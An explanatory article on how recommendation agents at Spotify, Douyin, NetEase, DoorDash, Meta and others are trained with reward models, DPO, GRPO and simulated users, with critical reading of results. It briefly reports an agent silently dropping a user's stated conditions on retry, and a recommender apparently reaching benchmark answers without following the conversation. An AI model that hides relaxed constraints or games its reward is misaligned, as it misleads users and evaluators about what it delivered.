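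The cycle also needs users before it can start. A newer Spotify agent had no real conversations to learn from, so Cardet (2026), in *Bootstrapping Conversational Recommendation Agents At Spotify*, turned single requests into synthetic conversations of several turns. A coding agent then helped find and fix mistakes in planning and tool use, which improved quality by 8% over a heavily hand-tuned prompt. In live tests, listening rose by 14% and weekly active users by 5%, while the skip rate fell by 5%. But these tests compared the agent with an older feature that could only refine a listening session, so the gains reflect the new product more than the synthetic data.

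### Why put a reward model back in front of DPO?

DPO does away with a separate reward model during training, but somebody still has to say which output in each pair is better.

Spotify has sometimes used human comparisons as training data. For its 2025 end-of-year feature, it used a language model to write about 1.4 billion stories, covering up to five notable days in each user's listening. Spotify's *Inside the Archive* describes training a small model that was cheap to run to imitate a larger one, then applying DPO to a small, carefully chosen set of human comparisons. People liked the small model's stories about as much as the larger model's. Human judges can probably agree on whether a story is witty and accurate, but they are less able to judge which playlist would suit one listener's parents.

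The listening log doesn't contain the comparison either, because the service played the listener only one playlist. A reward model estimates how this listener would have reacted to the other three. Spotify used a similar method before its language-model agents, training playlist agents against a model that predicted users' responses (TensorFlow blog, 2023). The resulting estimates correlated strongly with the results of live experiments, which is decent evidence that predicted reactions can substitute for real ones, at least for recommendations similar to those in the log.

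The other reason to use a reward model is that single sessions are noisy. Suppose people in situations like this one finish playlist A 70% of the time and playlist B 40% of the time. A developer who compares one session of each will see A finished and B abandoned 42% of the time, and the reverse 12% of the time. The rest are ties. So about 22% of the pairs that aren't ties rank the playlists in the wrong order. With 100 sessions of each, the chance that B has the higher finishing rate is below one in 100,000. A reward model pools evidence in roughly this way when it learns from many similar sessions. The developer can also drop pairs whose scores are nearly equal, since the model could easily have ranked them wrongly.

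Pooling feedback reduces accidental errors but not systematic ones. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes how the company's systems had treated everything people streamed as representative of their taste, including cartoon themes played for a child and ambient noise for falling asleep. If a parent plays the same theme to the end every morning, the repeated plays only increase the reward model's confidence that the parent likes it. Spotify responded by letting listeners exclude such music from their taste profiles. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes written taste profiles that can also take in users' feedback.

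Engineers must also choose which behaviour the reward model should predict. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that Spotify deployed in March 2025 to balance music against podcasts and other content. Its reward measures short-term engagement, and its designers leave long-term satisfaction to future work.

Services can also learn from what users write, which may be more informative than the same amount of behavioural data. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 item descriptions and each user's past reviews from six Amazon and Goodreads datasets. Without further training, GPT-5 did about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. Combining the text with interaction data worked best. A typed correction such as "less piano, Mum loves bossa nova" contains much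 less information than a full review, but the result suggests that a reward model should use such corrections as well as skips.

### MuChator's three phases of training

Douyin Music feeds its reward model's scores straight into GRPO without forming pairs. *MuChator* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for loosely worded requests, such as songs for a walk by the seaside. The team started from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, which had little information about Douyin's catalogue and none about its listeners.

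The first phase, music-knowledge pre-training, has three stages. The model first learns facts from song data, lyrics and encyclopaedia articles, then opinions and associations from comments, reviews and playlists. The final stage uses 16 billion tokens of user profiles and listening histories, compared with 4.6 billion tokens in the second stage.

Each history is a repeating sequence of situation, song and feedback:

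(s_1, i_1, f_1, s_2, i_2, f_2, …)

One step might be "Sunday evening, indie-rock track, skip". The model learns to predict the song from everything before it, then the feedback from everything up to and including the song. Each play trains it on two predictions, while the older approach Liang and colleagues describe trains only on the last song in each sequence. Adding feedback cut the model's perplexity on users' songs from 4.13 to 3.64. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses among at each step, so lower is better.

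Instruction tuning, the second phase, teaches the model to answer requests with a list. Few records link a typed request to one person's tastes, so Liang and colleagues created their own. They had a language model write requests that would suit particular songs, added real requests, and sorted them into about 40,000 clusters by meaning. For each user, a program takes a song the user has saved, randomly picks a request that goes with it, and gathers all the songs in that request's cluster. A ranking model then predicts which ten the user will like most, and those become the correct answer.

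In these examples, the user never made the request, and each request is paired with a song the user had already saved. A request on behalf of somebody else, such as the user's parents, hardly fits this scheme.

The third phase is reinforcement learning on users and requests that the second phase didn't include. For each request, the model produces eight lists, and each list gets a reward:

R = R_rel · λ_pers R_pers + Σ λ_rule R_rule

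The λs are weights. R_rel is relevance, R_pers is personalisation, and the sum covers four simple rules.

| Part of the reward | Source of the score | Effect on a dinner playlist |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A language model that Liang and colleagues trained as a judge; 0 or 1 | Gives loud rock a 0 |
| Personalisation | Douyin Music's live ranking model | Favours songs close to the listener's established tastes |
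| Format | Rule | Favours lists that the software can read |
| Factuality | Rule | Favours songs that exist in the catalogue |
| Diversity | Rule | Penalises repeated artists and near-duplicate titles |
| De-duplication | Rule | Discourages songs from the listener's recent favourites |

Because relevance multiplies personalisation, an irrelevant playlist gets no credit for personal appeal, even if the listener loves the songs. But relevance is scored only as pass or fail. If a quiet indie playlist and a bossa nova playlist both pass, with personalisation scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and do equally well on the rules, the indie playlist scores higher overall, even if the bossa nova suits the occasion far better.

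GRPO then compares the eight rewards. MuChator's version subtracts the group's average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so eight lists with nearly equal rewards change the model very little.

### What each part of MuChator contributed

Liang and colleagues removed parts of the training and measured the results on a test set from December 2025. Diversity here means how much of the catalogue the model's recommendations cover, and factuality is the share of recommended songs that exist in the catalogue.

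| Version | Personalisation | Relevance | Diversity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 37.1% | 28.8% | 52.9% |
| Instruction tuning only | 6.8 | 78.1% | 38.9% | 94.8% |
| Pre-training and instruction tuning | 7.3 | 87.8% | 63.1% | 98.4% |
| All three phases | 8.4 | 89.1% | 51.1% | 99.3% |
| All three, no personalisation reward | 6.8 | 90.5% | 45.7% | 99.1% |
| All three, no relevance reward | 10.5 | 43.0% | 27.4% | 98.6% |
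| All three, no rule rewards | 8.1 | 88.5% | 48.4% | 97.2% |

Nearly all the gain in relevance came before reinforcement learning, which mainly raised personalisation. The two models that produced these scores also supplied the rewards, and the personalisation model chose the lists for instruction tuning. The table is therefore good evidence that training improved the scores it rewarded, but much weaker evidence that listeners got better music.

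When the relevance reward was removed, personalisation rose to 10.5 but relevance fell by more than half, apparently because the model was serving people's established tastes with little regard to what they had typed. Past behaviour and the present request push a trained agent towards different recommendations, and the gate keeps this one answering the request.

Reinforcement learning also cut diversity from 63.1% to 51.1%. The diversity rule penalises repetition within one list, but it can't stop the model from recommending the same songs to many people. The personalisation reward doesn't seem to be the cause, since diversity was even lower without it.

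The live test ran for about a month and compared MuChator and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B with Douyin Music's existing search system, which doesn't use a language model. MuChator increased the number of days on which people played music by 46.49%, listening time by 77.36% and the click rate by 11.26%. The instruction-tuned model lowered all three, by 5.81%, 9.21% and 2.42%, even though nearly all the songs it recommended were real and its offline relevance was close to Gemini 3 Pro's. No group received a model with pre-training and instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, so the test can't isolate the reward model's contribution.

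A rise of 77% is unusually large for a music service. For comparison, the *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing an entire recommendation system with a single new model, which raised listening time by 6.30%.

| What changed | Compared with | Listening time |
|---|---|---|
| Playlist ranker (*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*) | Deployed ranker of equal capacity | +0.50% |
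| DPO at Spotify (daily.dev) | Not given | +4% |
| Whole recommendation system (*Sona Technical Report*) | Previous system | +6.30% |
| Spotify's conversational agent (Cardet) | Feature that only refined sessions | +14% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B (Liang and colleagues) | Music search | −9.21% |
| MuChator (Liang and colleagues) | Music search | +77.36% |

The gains are probably partly due to search being a weak baseline for vague requests, since it works best when people name a song or artist. Liang and colleagues say the gains hold for "all users", but they don't give group sizes or confidence intervals. If they counted only people who used the search or chat feature, 77% would be much less surprising.

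### When the reward model goes stale

A reward model learns from the requests and recommendations of a particular period, and the agent's success can make that data out of date. Complex requests rose by 12.3% after MuChator's launch. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were getting what they wanted, and they may well be right. The rise also means that a reward model fitted to earlier requests would have to score more complex requests, the kind it had learned least about.

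Repeated training can also magnify a fixed error. In the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β). Suppose a service uses each new model as the reference for the next round but keeps the old reward model. After *k* rounds, at the optimum,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

After *k* rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference, the policy is the one that a single round would give with β divided by *k*. The penalty for moving away from the reference limits how far the model moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If β is 1 and the reward model scores piano playlists 0.5 too high relative to bossa nova, the odds of recommending piano over bossa nova are 1.65 times too high after one round and about 12 times too high after five. In practice the drift would be slower. Keeping the original model as the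 reference would restore the limit, but would also restrain useful changes.

Refitting the reward model is a more direct fix. TuneJury, a reward model for machine-generated music, does a limited version of this for each new music generator. A handful of preference pairs is used to fit a single correction, which is added to all of that generator's scores. This helps in comparing the new system with older ones, but it wouldn't help in choosing DPO pairs for the cycle. Both playlists in a pair come from the same agent, and adding the same amount to both scores leaves their order unchanged.

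### Learning from what the system chose to show

Refitting the reward model doesn't show how people would have reacted to songs the service never played. The same missing data causes false rejections in DPO pairs. If the reward model overrates a piano playlist, the agent plays it, people skip it, and the next version corrects the score. But if the model underrates bossa nova, the agent doesn't play it, so there are no reactions from which to correct the score. Refitting therefore corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates, and more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

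Generating new candidates helps only if bossa nova is among them and the reward model scores it well. MuChator's pre-training has a related weakness because Douyin Music is mostly a continuous feed, with over 90% of listening time in background playback. A model that learns to predict a user's next song is therefore partly learning to predict what the old recommender would have played. A full listen in the background is also weak evidence of enjoyment, since the listener may not have picked up the phone to skip the song.

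A standard statistical correction gives users' reactions more weight when the recommendation is rare. If the service plays bossa nova in 1% of the sessions where it might fit, each reaction to it counts 1/0.01 = 100 times. On average this makes up for how rarely the service plays it, but one accidental skip also counts as a hundred. The correction can't help if the service never plays bossa nova, because there are no reactions to weight.

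The problem is also hard to spot by testing on old logs, because they contain the same gaps. The new Spotify ranker with the 0.50% gain was trained to keep its internal description of a track from overlapping with its descriptions of the listener and the session. It performed about the same as its predecessor on old logs, and only the live experiment showed that it was better.

Experiments can collect some of the missing reactions. HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, describes a study with Spotify that used a large experiment to predict which of several algorithmic DJs would lead each person to play the most songs. Choosing a DJ for each person gave up to 3.7% more streams than giving everyone the DJ that did best on average. To gather such data, a service has to give some listeners a DJ that its current model predicts they will like less.

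## How does the agent work out what a user is asking for?

A music service can fill gaps in its data by playing people songs they probably won't like, but this makes listening worse for them. Letting them type what they want is less disruptive, but the agent then has to interpret the words correctly. If it wrongly takes "with my parents" to mean music from the parents' youth, even a perfect ranking model will be ranking the wrong songs.

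### Checking an interpretation against the catalogue

A user who types "Africa" into a music app may want the popular song by Toto, but in the text that language models learn from, the word usually refers to the continent. Wang and colleagues at NetEase Cloud Music repeatedly saw Melo, their music agent, misread requests in this way. The search tools worked, but Melo used them to search for the wrong thing, and the results made its misreading look like a confident answer.

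Melo's five stages divide the work as follows:

1. *Understand* turns the request into a structured record of the songs, artists and genres it mentions, its conditions, and any relevant facts about the user's tastes.
2. *Plan* chooses the tools and what to ask of each one.
3. *Execute* runs the tools in parallel and merges what they find. They include the service's existing search and ranking systems and a newer model that goes straight from a description to tracks in the catalogue.
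4. *Reflect* checks whether there are enough candidates and whether they cover the request. It can send the work back to the planning stage, at most twice.
5. *Synthesize* picks the final tracks and writes a short explanation.

Every stage except Execute uses a language model. Each stage has fixed input and output formats, so engineers can trace a bad playlist to the stage that caused it and add a check there without rebuilding the rest.

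The agent uses three checks to handle the "Africa" problem. It first looks up each possible song or artist in the live catalogue, which returns its type, whether it is available, and roughly how popular it is. Rules in the prompt then tell the model how to weigh that evidence, such as to treat a plausible name with very few plays as a doubtful match, and to flag a short ambiguous word instead of silently choosing a meaning. Finally, plan-time guards, partly written in ordinary program code, block plans that match known mistakes, such as overlooking a "not" or treating the "play" in "play X" as part of a title. The agent must then use a broader query or a safer tool.

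To test the checks, Wang and colleagues ran the same queries through four versions of Melo, three times each.

| Checks in place | Songs or artists misidentified |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Catalogue lookup | 13.4% |
| Lookup and prompt rules | 10.8% |
| Lookup, prompt rules and plan-time guards | 9.6% |

The lookup accounts for about half of the improvement. The last step, from 10.8% to 9.6%, is smaller than the variation between runs of the full system (a standard deviation of 2.1 points), so the evidence that the guards help is weak. Without any checks, most errors were empty results rather than wrong songs, so the checks often found songs for requests that would otherwise have returned nothing. They also added a little over four seconds to a typical request.

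The test left out queries with more than one good reading, so it can't show how well Melo handles them. *Agentic Multi-Source Grounding for Enhanced Query Intent Understanding* (Aboah Boateng, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such queries at DoorDash, an American delivery company. The query "Wildflower", for example, could mean a restaurant chain (the paper changes its real name) or a bunch of flowers. The system retrieves matching catalogue entries and lets the model search the web if it needs to. The model then returns up to two readings in order of likelihood. The system makes the final choice using a table of rules, which draws on which reading has usually prevailed in the past.

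Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 90.7% on about 5,000 rare queries. Catalogue entries added 8.3 points, web search 3.2 and the second reading 1.5. In early live results, the click rate rose from 31.7% to 34.4% and the purchase rate from 6.7% to 6.9% on searches where the old and new systems disagreed. But the rules give everyone the same reading of "Wildflower", so someone who orders flowers every Friday still sees restaurants first. Aboah Boateng and colleagues designed the last step so that DoorDash could add a customer's location and past orders later.

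### What a retry gives up

An agent can also interpret a request correctly and still find almost nothing that fits. Melo used to fill the gap with popular songs, which often weren't what the user wanted. Now the Reflect stage first tries rewriting the interpretation or relaxing a condition.

When the search for niche Icelandic post-punk returned almost nothing, Reflect sent the planner a written note on what was wrong and what to loosen, and the planner used it to broaden the search. Including the reason for the failure lets the planner make a useful change on the second attempt instead of just running the same plan again.

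Retries happened in 5.8% of test sessions, and 59% of those sessions recovered, meaning that Reflect eventually accepted the results. Wang and colleagues checked the recovered sessions by hand and found that 77% had kept the core of the request. These percentages are consistent with about 52 retried sessions, of which 31 recovered and 24 stayed faithful to the request. So fewer than half of the retried sessions ended with accepted results that matched the core of the request, though with so few sessions, a handful of different outcomes would noticeably change the rates.

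One recovered session began with a request for slow Mongolian-language rock from the 1960s by female singers. The first search found nothing. For the second, the agent dropped the decade, language, female singers and slow tempo without saying so. This produced a full 20-track playlist of Mongolian-flavoured rock, including songs by the well-known singer Tengger and some horse-head fiddle instrumentals.

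Wang and colleagues argue that a playable list on the right theme is more useful than an empty one that respects every condition. That seems right for somebody who is exploring, but less convincing for the dinner listener if the agent drops the condition that keeps their parents from hearing songs with swearing. The simplest remedy would be for the agent to list the conditions it relaxed, which would keep the playlist and let the listener object.

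Retries are also slow. The median session without one takes 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the language model, and a retry adds about 16 seconds. Melo streams its progress so that people aren't looking at a blank screen. In a separate comparison, turning retries on raised the median time for all sessions by 4.1 seconds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the time spent on retries, spread across all sessions. But adding 16 seconds to 5.8% of sessions averages less than one second per session, so most of the increase probably has another cause.

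These rates don't describe ordinary traffic, because the 298 test queries over-represent hard cases by design. About 35% have ambiguous names, 40% are complex or obscure, and only 25% are routine.

The live A/B test ran from 2 April to 10 May with around a million users. All of them had the existing playlist features, and half could also use Muse Mix, the playlist feature that Melo powers. With Muse Mix, the main retention measure rose by more than 2 percentage points and the main engagement measure by more than a minute. Both measures cover all the playlist features together, so people weren't just moving from an old feature to the new one. Wang and colleagues don't define the measures precisely or give confidence intervals, and they acknowledge that novelty could explain part of the rise. The test is decent evidence that people like making playlists by typing, but because it only compared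 having Muse Mix with not having it, it can't show whether the catalogue checks or the retries contributed.

### Does the machinery matter as much as the model?

The language model that controls Melo is not fine-tuned. Its designers propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that progress at this scale depends as much on the system for catching a model's mistakes as on the model itself. Their own experience supports part of this. A free-running agent failed too often for production, and the checks later cut misidentification by nearly half without any change to the model. But the published experiments vary only the system around the model, so they show that this system matters but not whether a better model would have helped more.

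The DoorDash results allow a rough comparison, because Aboah Boateng and colleagues tested several models on the same representative sample of searches.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 83.2% |
| DoorDash's older system | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with catalogue, web search and two readings | 94.0% |

Moving from the small GPT model to the large one gained 3.4 points, while adding the machinery to Gemini gained 10.9. This favours the hypothesis, but some of the larger gain may have come from the full system's prompt, which included DoorDash policies, such as a preference for restaurants, that the other models could not have guessed. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger one would presumably recognise more restaurant chains, although no model can learn from public text what a particular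 shop has in stock this evening.

A catalogue check can confirm that Toto's "Africa" exists and that people play it, but not that this listener wanted it. Only the listener can confirm that, usually by reacting to what the agent offers.

### Turning a comment into likes, dislikes and a plan

Many people find it easier to object to something in front of them than to describe what they want from scratch. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built RecBot around this idea in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*. It lets shoppers type comments directly into a shopping feed instead of opening a separate chat. About 57% of these comments on RecBot's platform are negative. In one real session, a shopper looking at short skirts asked for long ones for autumn, then light blue, then a price around 200, and then no floral dresses. The fourth feed contained a dress they loved.

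RecBot splits the work between two language-model agents, a parser and a planner. The parser reads the current feed R_t, the comment c_t and the stored preferences P_t, and writes an updated set of preferences:

(R_t, c_t, P_t) → P_{t+1}

It sorts these into likes and dislikes, and marks each as hard or soft. A hard constraint is something a program can check against an item's data, such as a price limit. A soft one is a matter of degree. If the dinner listener had already ruled out explicit lyrics, then after "less piano, Mum loves bossa nova" the record might look like this:

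| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | – | Bossa nova |
| Dislikes | Explicit lyrics | Piano |

The parser updates the record according to the user's comment. If the comment expresses satisfaction or is neutral, the parser keeps the old preferences. If it adds a compatible preference, the parser merges it with the old ones. If it contradicts an earlier preference, often with a phrase like "instead of" or "no longer interested in", the parser replaces only the part that conflicts. "Less piano" doesn't conflict with the ban on explicit lyrics, so the parser keeps the ban. The agent can work from this short record instead of rereading the whole conversation at every turn.

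The planner turns this record into a sequence of tool calls. A filter removes anything that breaks a hard constraint. A matcher scores the remaining items against the likes, an attenuator subtracts points for resemblance to the dislikes, and an aggregator adds up the results. The planner leaves out tools that a comment doesn't need. For an item *i* that passes the filter, the full calculation is

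s(i) = α · s_sem(i) + (1 − α) · s_hist(i) − β · s_neg(i)

s_sem measures how closely the item's description matches the stated likes. s_hist measures how well it fits the person's past behaviour, with more weight on the parts of their history that resemble the request. s_neg is its similarity to the stated dislikes. α divides the weight between the words and the history, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

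The choice of α can change the outcome. The scores below are invented, with β at 0.5.

| Track | Matches request | Fits history | Resembles "piano" | Score, α = 0.7 | Score, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bossa nova guitar | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Quiet piano piece | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Indie-rock favourite | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

The parents hear bossa nova when α is 0.7 but indie rock when it is 0.3, even though the parser interpreted the comment correctly. An agent can therefore seem to have misunderstood a request when in fact an engineer gave it too little weight.

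Threads, Meta's text-based social network, translates comments more strictly. Its Dear Algo feature accepts requests such as "more NBA news" or "less politics". In *Dear Algo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model matches each phrase to a fixed vocabulary of topics and combines the topics with AND, OR and NOT into a query that the feed can run repeatedly on new posts. In their worked example, a user asks for more women's basketball analysis and "fewer score spoilers", and the plan becomes two required topics and NOT spoilers, which turns "fewer" into "none". By the same logic, "less piano" would remove all piano tracks, whereas RecBot's penalty would still let an outstanding one through. But a strict rule suits users who do mean "none", and engineers can inspect it more easily than a sum of similarity scores.

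Mistakes also last longer on Threads. A request adjusts the feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, so the designers would rather leave out good posts than let in bad ones. They use a language model to judge whether each post fits the request, and had people audit its judgements. The auditors agreed with the model on 84 of the 89 posts it had passed as relevant, or 94.4%. The model had held back 92 of the 176 posts that they considered relevant, though the sample deliberately included many borderline cases. The auditors often disagreed with one another at first, so both figures are less certain than they appear.

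People opened Threads 4% to 9% more often in the week after they first used Dear Algo than in the week before. The study had no control group, and someone who asks for more NBA news may already be using the app more because the play-offs have started. Wang and colleagues at Meta recommend a randomised trial as the next step.

### Training RecBot, and what shoppers did with it

GPT-4.1 was good at both of RecBot's jobs, but it was too expensive to run for a whole shopping platform and raised privacy concerns. Tang and colleagues therefore used it to teach a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B. They gave a simulated shopper a personality and a target item, and had it comment on one feed after another while a GPT-4.1 version of RecBot responded. Each round produced a correct parse and a correct tool plan for the smaller model to reproduce. The smaller model is trained only by imitation, without preference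 pairs or rewards, so its training doesn't show which of two plans would have worked better.

The table shows how often the target item reached the top five in simulations with data from Taobao, the Chinese shopping service. InteRecAgent is an earlier language-model agent that also has tools and a memory.

| System | One comment | Up to five rounds | Five rounds, target changes |
|---|---|---|---|
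| InteRecAgent | 15.7% | 18.4% | 16.9% |
| RecBot, Qwen3-14B before training | 29.6% | 35.1% | 20.4% |
| RecBot, Qwen3-14B after training | 35.4% | 38.5% | 25.6% |
| RecBot, GPT-4.1 | 39.3% | 41.1% | 22.9% |

RecBot nearly doubled InteRecAgent's score in the first two tests before any training, so most of its advantage there comes from the parser and the tools. Imitation added another three to six points. In the last test, the simulated shopper starts out looking for the wrong item and switches to the right one in the third round. All the systems did worse, partly because only three rounds remain. The trained student beat its teacher in this test, and by more on a film dataset (33.5% to 26.0%). This may be because the student learned from simulated conversations very like those in the test. All the simulated shoppers also knew exactly which item they wanted, unlike many people browsing a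 shop.

The live results are more modest. Over three months on the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform, RecBot raised additions to the basket by 1.28%, the value of sales by 1.40% and the variety of categories people clicked on by 1.44%. Negative feedback fell by 0.71%. Tang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but all six measures they report improved.

Human reviewers found that the next feed fully met the shopper's command 88.9% of the time. This measures whether the feed followed the command, which is only part of understanding what the shopper wants. If a shopper says "no floral dresses" and gets striped ones, the feed passes, even if the shopper no longer wanted dresses at all.

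The effect also depended on how much people had complained before. Compared with people using the older menu of fixed complaints, those using the text box gave 2.4% to 3.3% less negative feedback if they had a low to moderately high number of past complaints, but 1.6% more if they had between 100 and 200. Tang and colleagues describe this second group as chronically dissatisfied and hard to please. Another possibility is that they use the box most and so encounter its errors most often, since it gets one command in nine wrong.

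### Finding the turn that went wrong

In RecBot, a user's comments change the next set of items. In a longer conversation, the agent also has to learn when to ask, when to recommend and when to try something else, and it can't tell from a bad ending alone which reply caused it. Suppose the agent offers solo piano, the listener asks for something warmer, the agent offers different solo piano, and the listener gives up. Marking the whole conversation as a failure would penalise the good replies along with the bad ones. A more careful method tries several replies at each turn and simulates the rest of the conversation after each one. This takes many more simulations, and chance events later in a conversation can still make a good reply look bad.

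Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization (ECPO) avoids both. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent*, borrow an idea from consumer research of the 1970s, that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. The method looks for that gap after every reply:

1. A simulated user, with a personality drawn from real product reviews and a target item, talks to the agent.
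2. After each reply, the simulated user gives it a score out of five: up to two points for flexibility, two for coherence and one for guiding the conversation. It also writes down the reason.
3. If the score is below four, a second language model rewrites the reply, using the conversation so far and the reason for the low score. Its instructions allow only limited changes.
4. The rewritten reply and the original become a preference pair, and DPO trains the agent on many such pairs.

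In the DPO loss, the request *x* is now the conversation up to that turn, y_w is the rewritten reply and y_l is the original. For the second piano recommendation, the reason might be, "I asked for something warmer and got more of the same, and it never asked what my parents like." The rewritten reply might ask about the parents before suggesting anything, and the agent could store the answer for next time. With a small edit, the two replies differ mainly in the fault, so training mostly targets that fault. A small edit also keeps the preferred reply close to something the agent might have said anyway.

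Feng and colleagues started from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate successful conversations by an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, then applied ECPO. They tested each version on 100 tasks in each of three areas, and GPT-4o compared that version's conversations with those of the GPT-4o mini agent.

| Version | Found the target: books, games, Yelp | Preferred to the GPT-4o mini agent: books, games, Yelp |
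|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34%, 7%, 22% | 28%, 46%, 38% |
| After imitation | 54%, 41%, 44% | 48%, 42%, 47% |
| After ECPO | 56%, 41%, 45% | 57%, 56%, 63% |

ECPO clearly improved the conversations, by 9 to 16 points. How often the agent found the right item changed by only one or two tasks in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The larger gain in conversation isn't surprising, because the scoring in step 2 rewards flexibility, coherence and guidance, the same three qualities on which GPT-4o judged the results. Two human annotators also preferred the ECPO agent to the GPT-4o mini one, which makes it less likely that the method only raised the automatic judge's scores without improving the conversations.

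In one pair of test conversations, a simulated user wanted a children's story about immigrants settling into a new home. The agent trained only by imitation suggested *What If All the Kids Are White?*, a guide for teachers, and suggested it again after the user re-explained the request. The ECPO agent's first suggestion was also wrong, but it then asked whether the user was interested only in the challenges immigrants face or also in cultural identity and community. Its next recommendation was the target, *Rosa's Song*, a picture book about a Korean boy in a new apartment building.

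ECPO needed 500 simulated conversations to build its training pairs, while methods that judge whole conversations needed 1,000 and those that simulate several continuations needed 2,500. These counts leave out ECPO's extra calls for scoring and rewriting, so the actual difference in computation is smaller. ECPO also worked better than the other methods. Judging whole conversations helped only a little, and simulating continuations made the agent worse, probably because of noise in the simulations.

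The written reasons seem to matter. Feng and colleagues replaced them with one general set of rewriting instructions, based on a human review of the agent's usual faults. The agent then found the target 3 to 6 points less often than with full ECPO, and on Yelp it won 48% of comparisons instead of 63%. They also found that the lowest-scoring replies gave the most improvement per training pair, so a developer with a small budget could start with those.

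### When the simulated user is wrong

ECPO's simulated user is given the target item in advance, which is useful for training, but a real conversation has no known target. *User Simulator-Guided Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Reasoning LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (Xiang, Pan and Wei, 2026) trains a simulator to infer the user's wishes from the conversation alone, and lets it comment on the recommendations for up to five turns. The paper then trains the recommender with GRPO, using rewards that depend on whether the right film is in the top ten, how high it ranks, whether the agent's summary of the user's tastes resembles a reference summary, and whether the output follows the required format.

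Errors can build up. If the simulator wrongly infers that somebody likes comedy, the next list contains more comedies, and the simulator bases its next comment on that list. To find out how much the comments contributed, Xiang and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant chat in one test. In another, they hid the recommendations from the simulator, so that it could comment only on the original conversation. The figures show how often the right film was in the top ten on the INSPIRED set of film conversations.

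| Comments from the simulator | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.1% | 25.6% | 27.3% |
| Irrelevant chat | 16.1% | 18.5% | 18.1% |
| Without seeing the recommendations | 16.1% | 17.1% | 16.7% |

Nearly all the improvement after the first turn depends on comments about what the agent has just recommended. This fits RecBot's design, in which people respond to items on the screen.

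However, a worked example in the same paper suggests that the recommender sometimes reaches the right film without following those comments. The user in the original conversation loves *Guardians of the Galaxy*, Iron Man and the Avengers, and the simulator twice asks for superhero team-ups with villains like Thanos. The recommender's written reasoning concludes that the user prefers dark crime dramas with strong performances. The recommender then ranks *Joker* first, which counts as a success because *Joker* is the recorded answer.

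Almost nothing in the comments supports that conclusion. The model is rewarded for finding the recorded film and for matching a reference summary, so it may have learned which films tend to be the answer in conversations like this one. In the music benchmark that Suresh audited, a recommender could also earn full marks for recommending a song other than the one the listener had just asked for by name.

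## How does an agent learn when to call a tool and how to use the result?

Like a bad reply in a conversation, a bad tool call can spoil a recommendation several steps later. Suppose the agent handles the dinner request by looking up the listener's profile, searching for "calm acoustic", reading the details of five of the tracks it finds, and playing a list of solo piano. The listener skips every track. The search may have been too narrow, or it may have found plenty of bossa nova that the agent overlooked, and the skips don't show which of these happened.

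The credit assignment problem is working out which steps led to a good or bad result. It gets harder as the trajectory gets longer. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final recommendation for one request. Basic GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, points out that one wrong call at the third step then brings the same penalty to dozens of correct steps after it. Melo avoids the problem by leaving its controller untrained.

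### AgenticRec: one score for the whole trajectory

*AGENTICREC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single score and trains an agent on it end to end. The agent runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each task gives it up to ten of a person's past Amazon purchases and a list of 20 products, one of which the person bought next. The agent has to rank the ten products most likely to be that purchase. It gets no typed request, but it can use four kinds of tool.

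| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| User profile | A summary of the person's lasting tastes, which a language model wrote in advance |
| Item information | A product's category, price and ratings, or an overview of all 20 candidates |
| Behavioural statistics | The person's interests in recent sessions, and what they rated high or low |
| Collaborative information | What similar people bought, and which products appeal to the same buyers |

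The agent repeatedly reasons, calls tools and reads the results until it is ready to recommend. In one test task, the person had bought accessories for the GameCube, an old Nintendo console, and next bought *Pokémon Legends: Arceus*, a game for the much newer Switch. The untrained model without tools looked for products with "GameCube" in the name. The trained agent used data about similar buyers to infer an interest in Nintendo generally, then looked up the details of the most promising candidates.

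Training rewards each attempt as follows.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right product in the top ten | Its NDCG: 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3, 0.29 at rank 10 |
| Right product first, after at least one tool call | 1 + 0.1 |
| Valid list without the right product | −0.5 |
| Invalid output, or more than ten tool calls | −1 |

GRPO then compares attempts at the same task. Li and colleagues use eight attempts, but four are enough to show the arithmetic here. The four rewards have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.823.

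| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a tool and puts the right product first | 1.1 | (1.1 − 0.025) / 0.823 = 1.31 |
| Puts it third | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Leaves it out | −0.5 | −0.64 |
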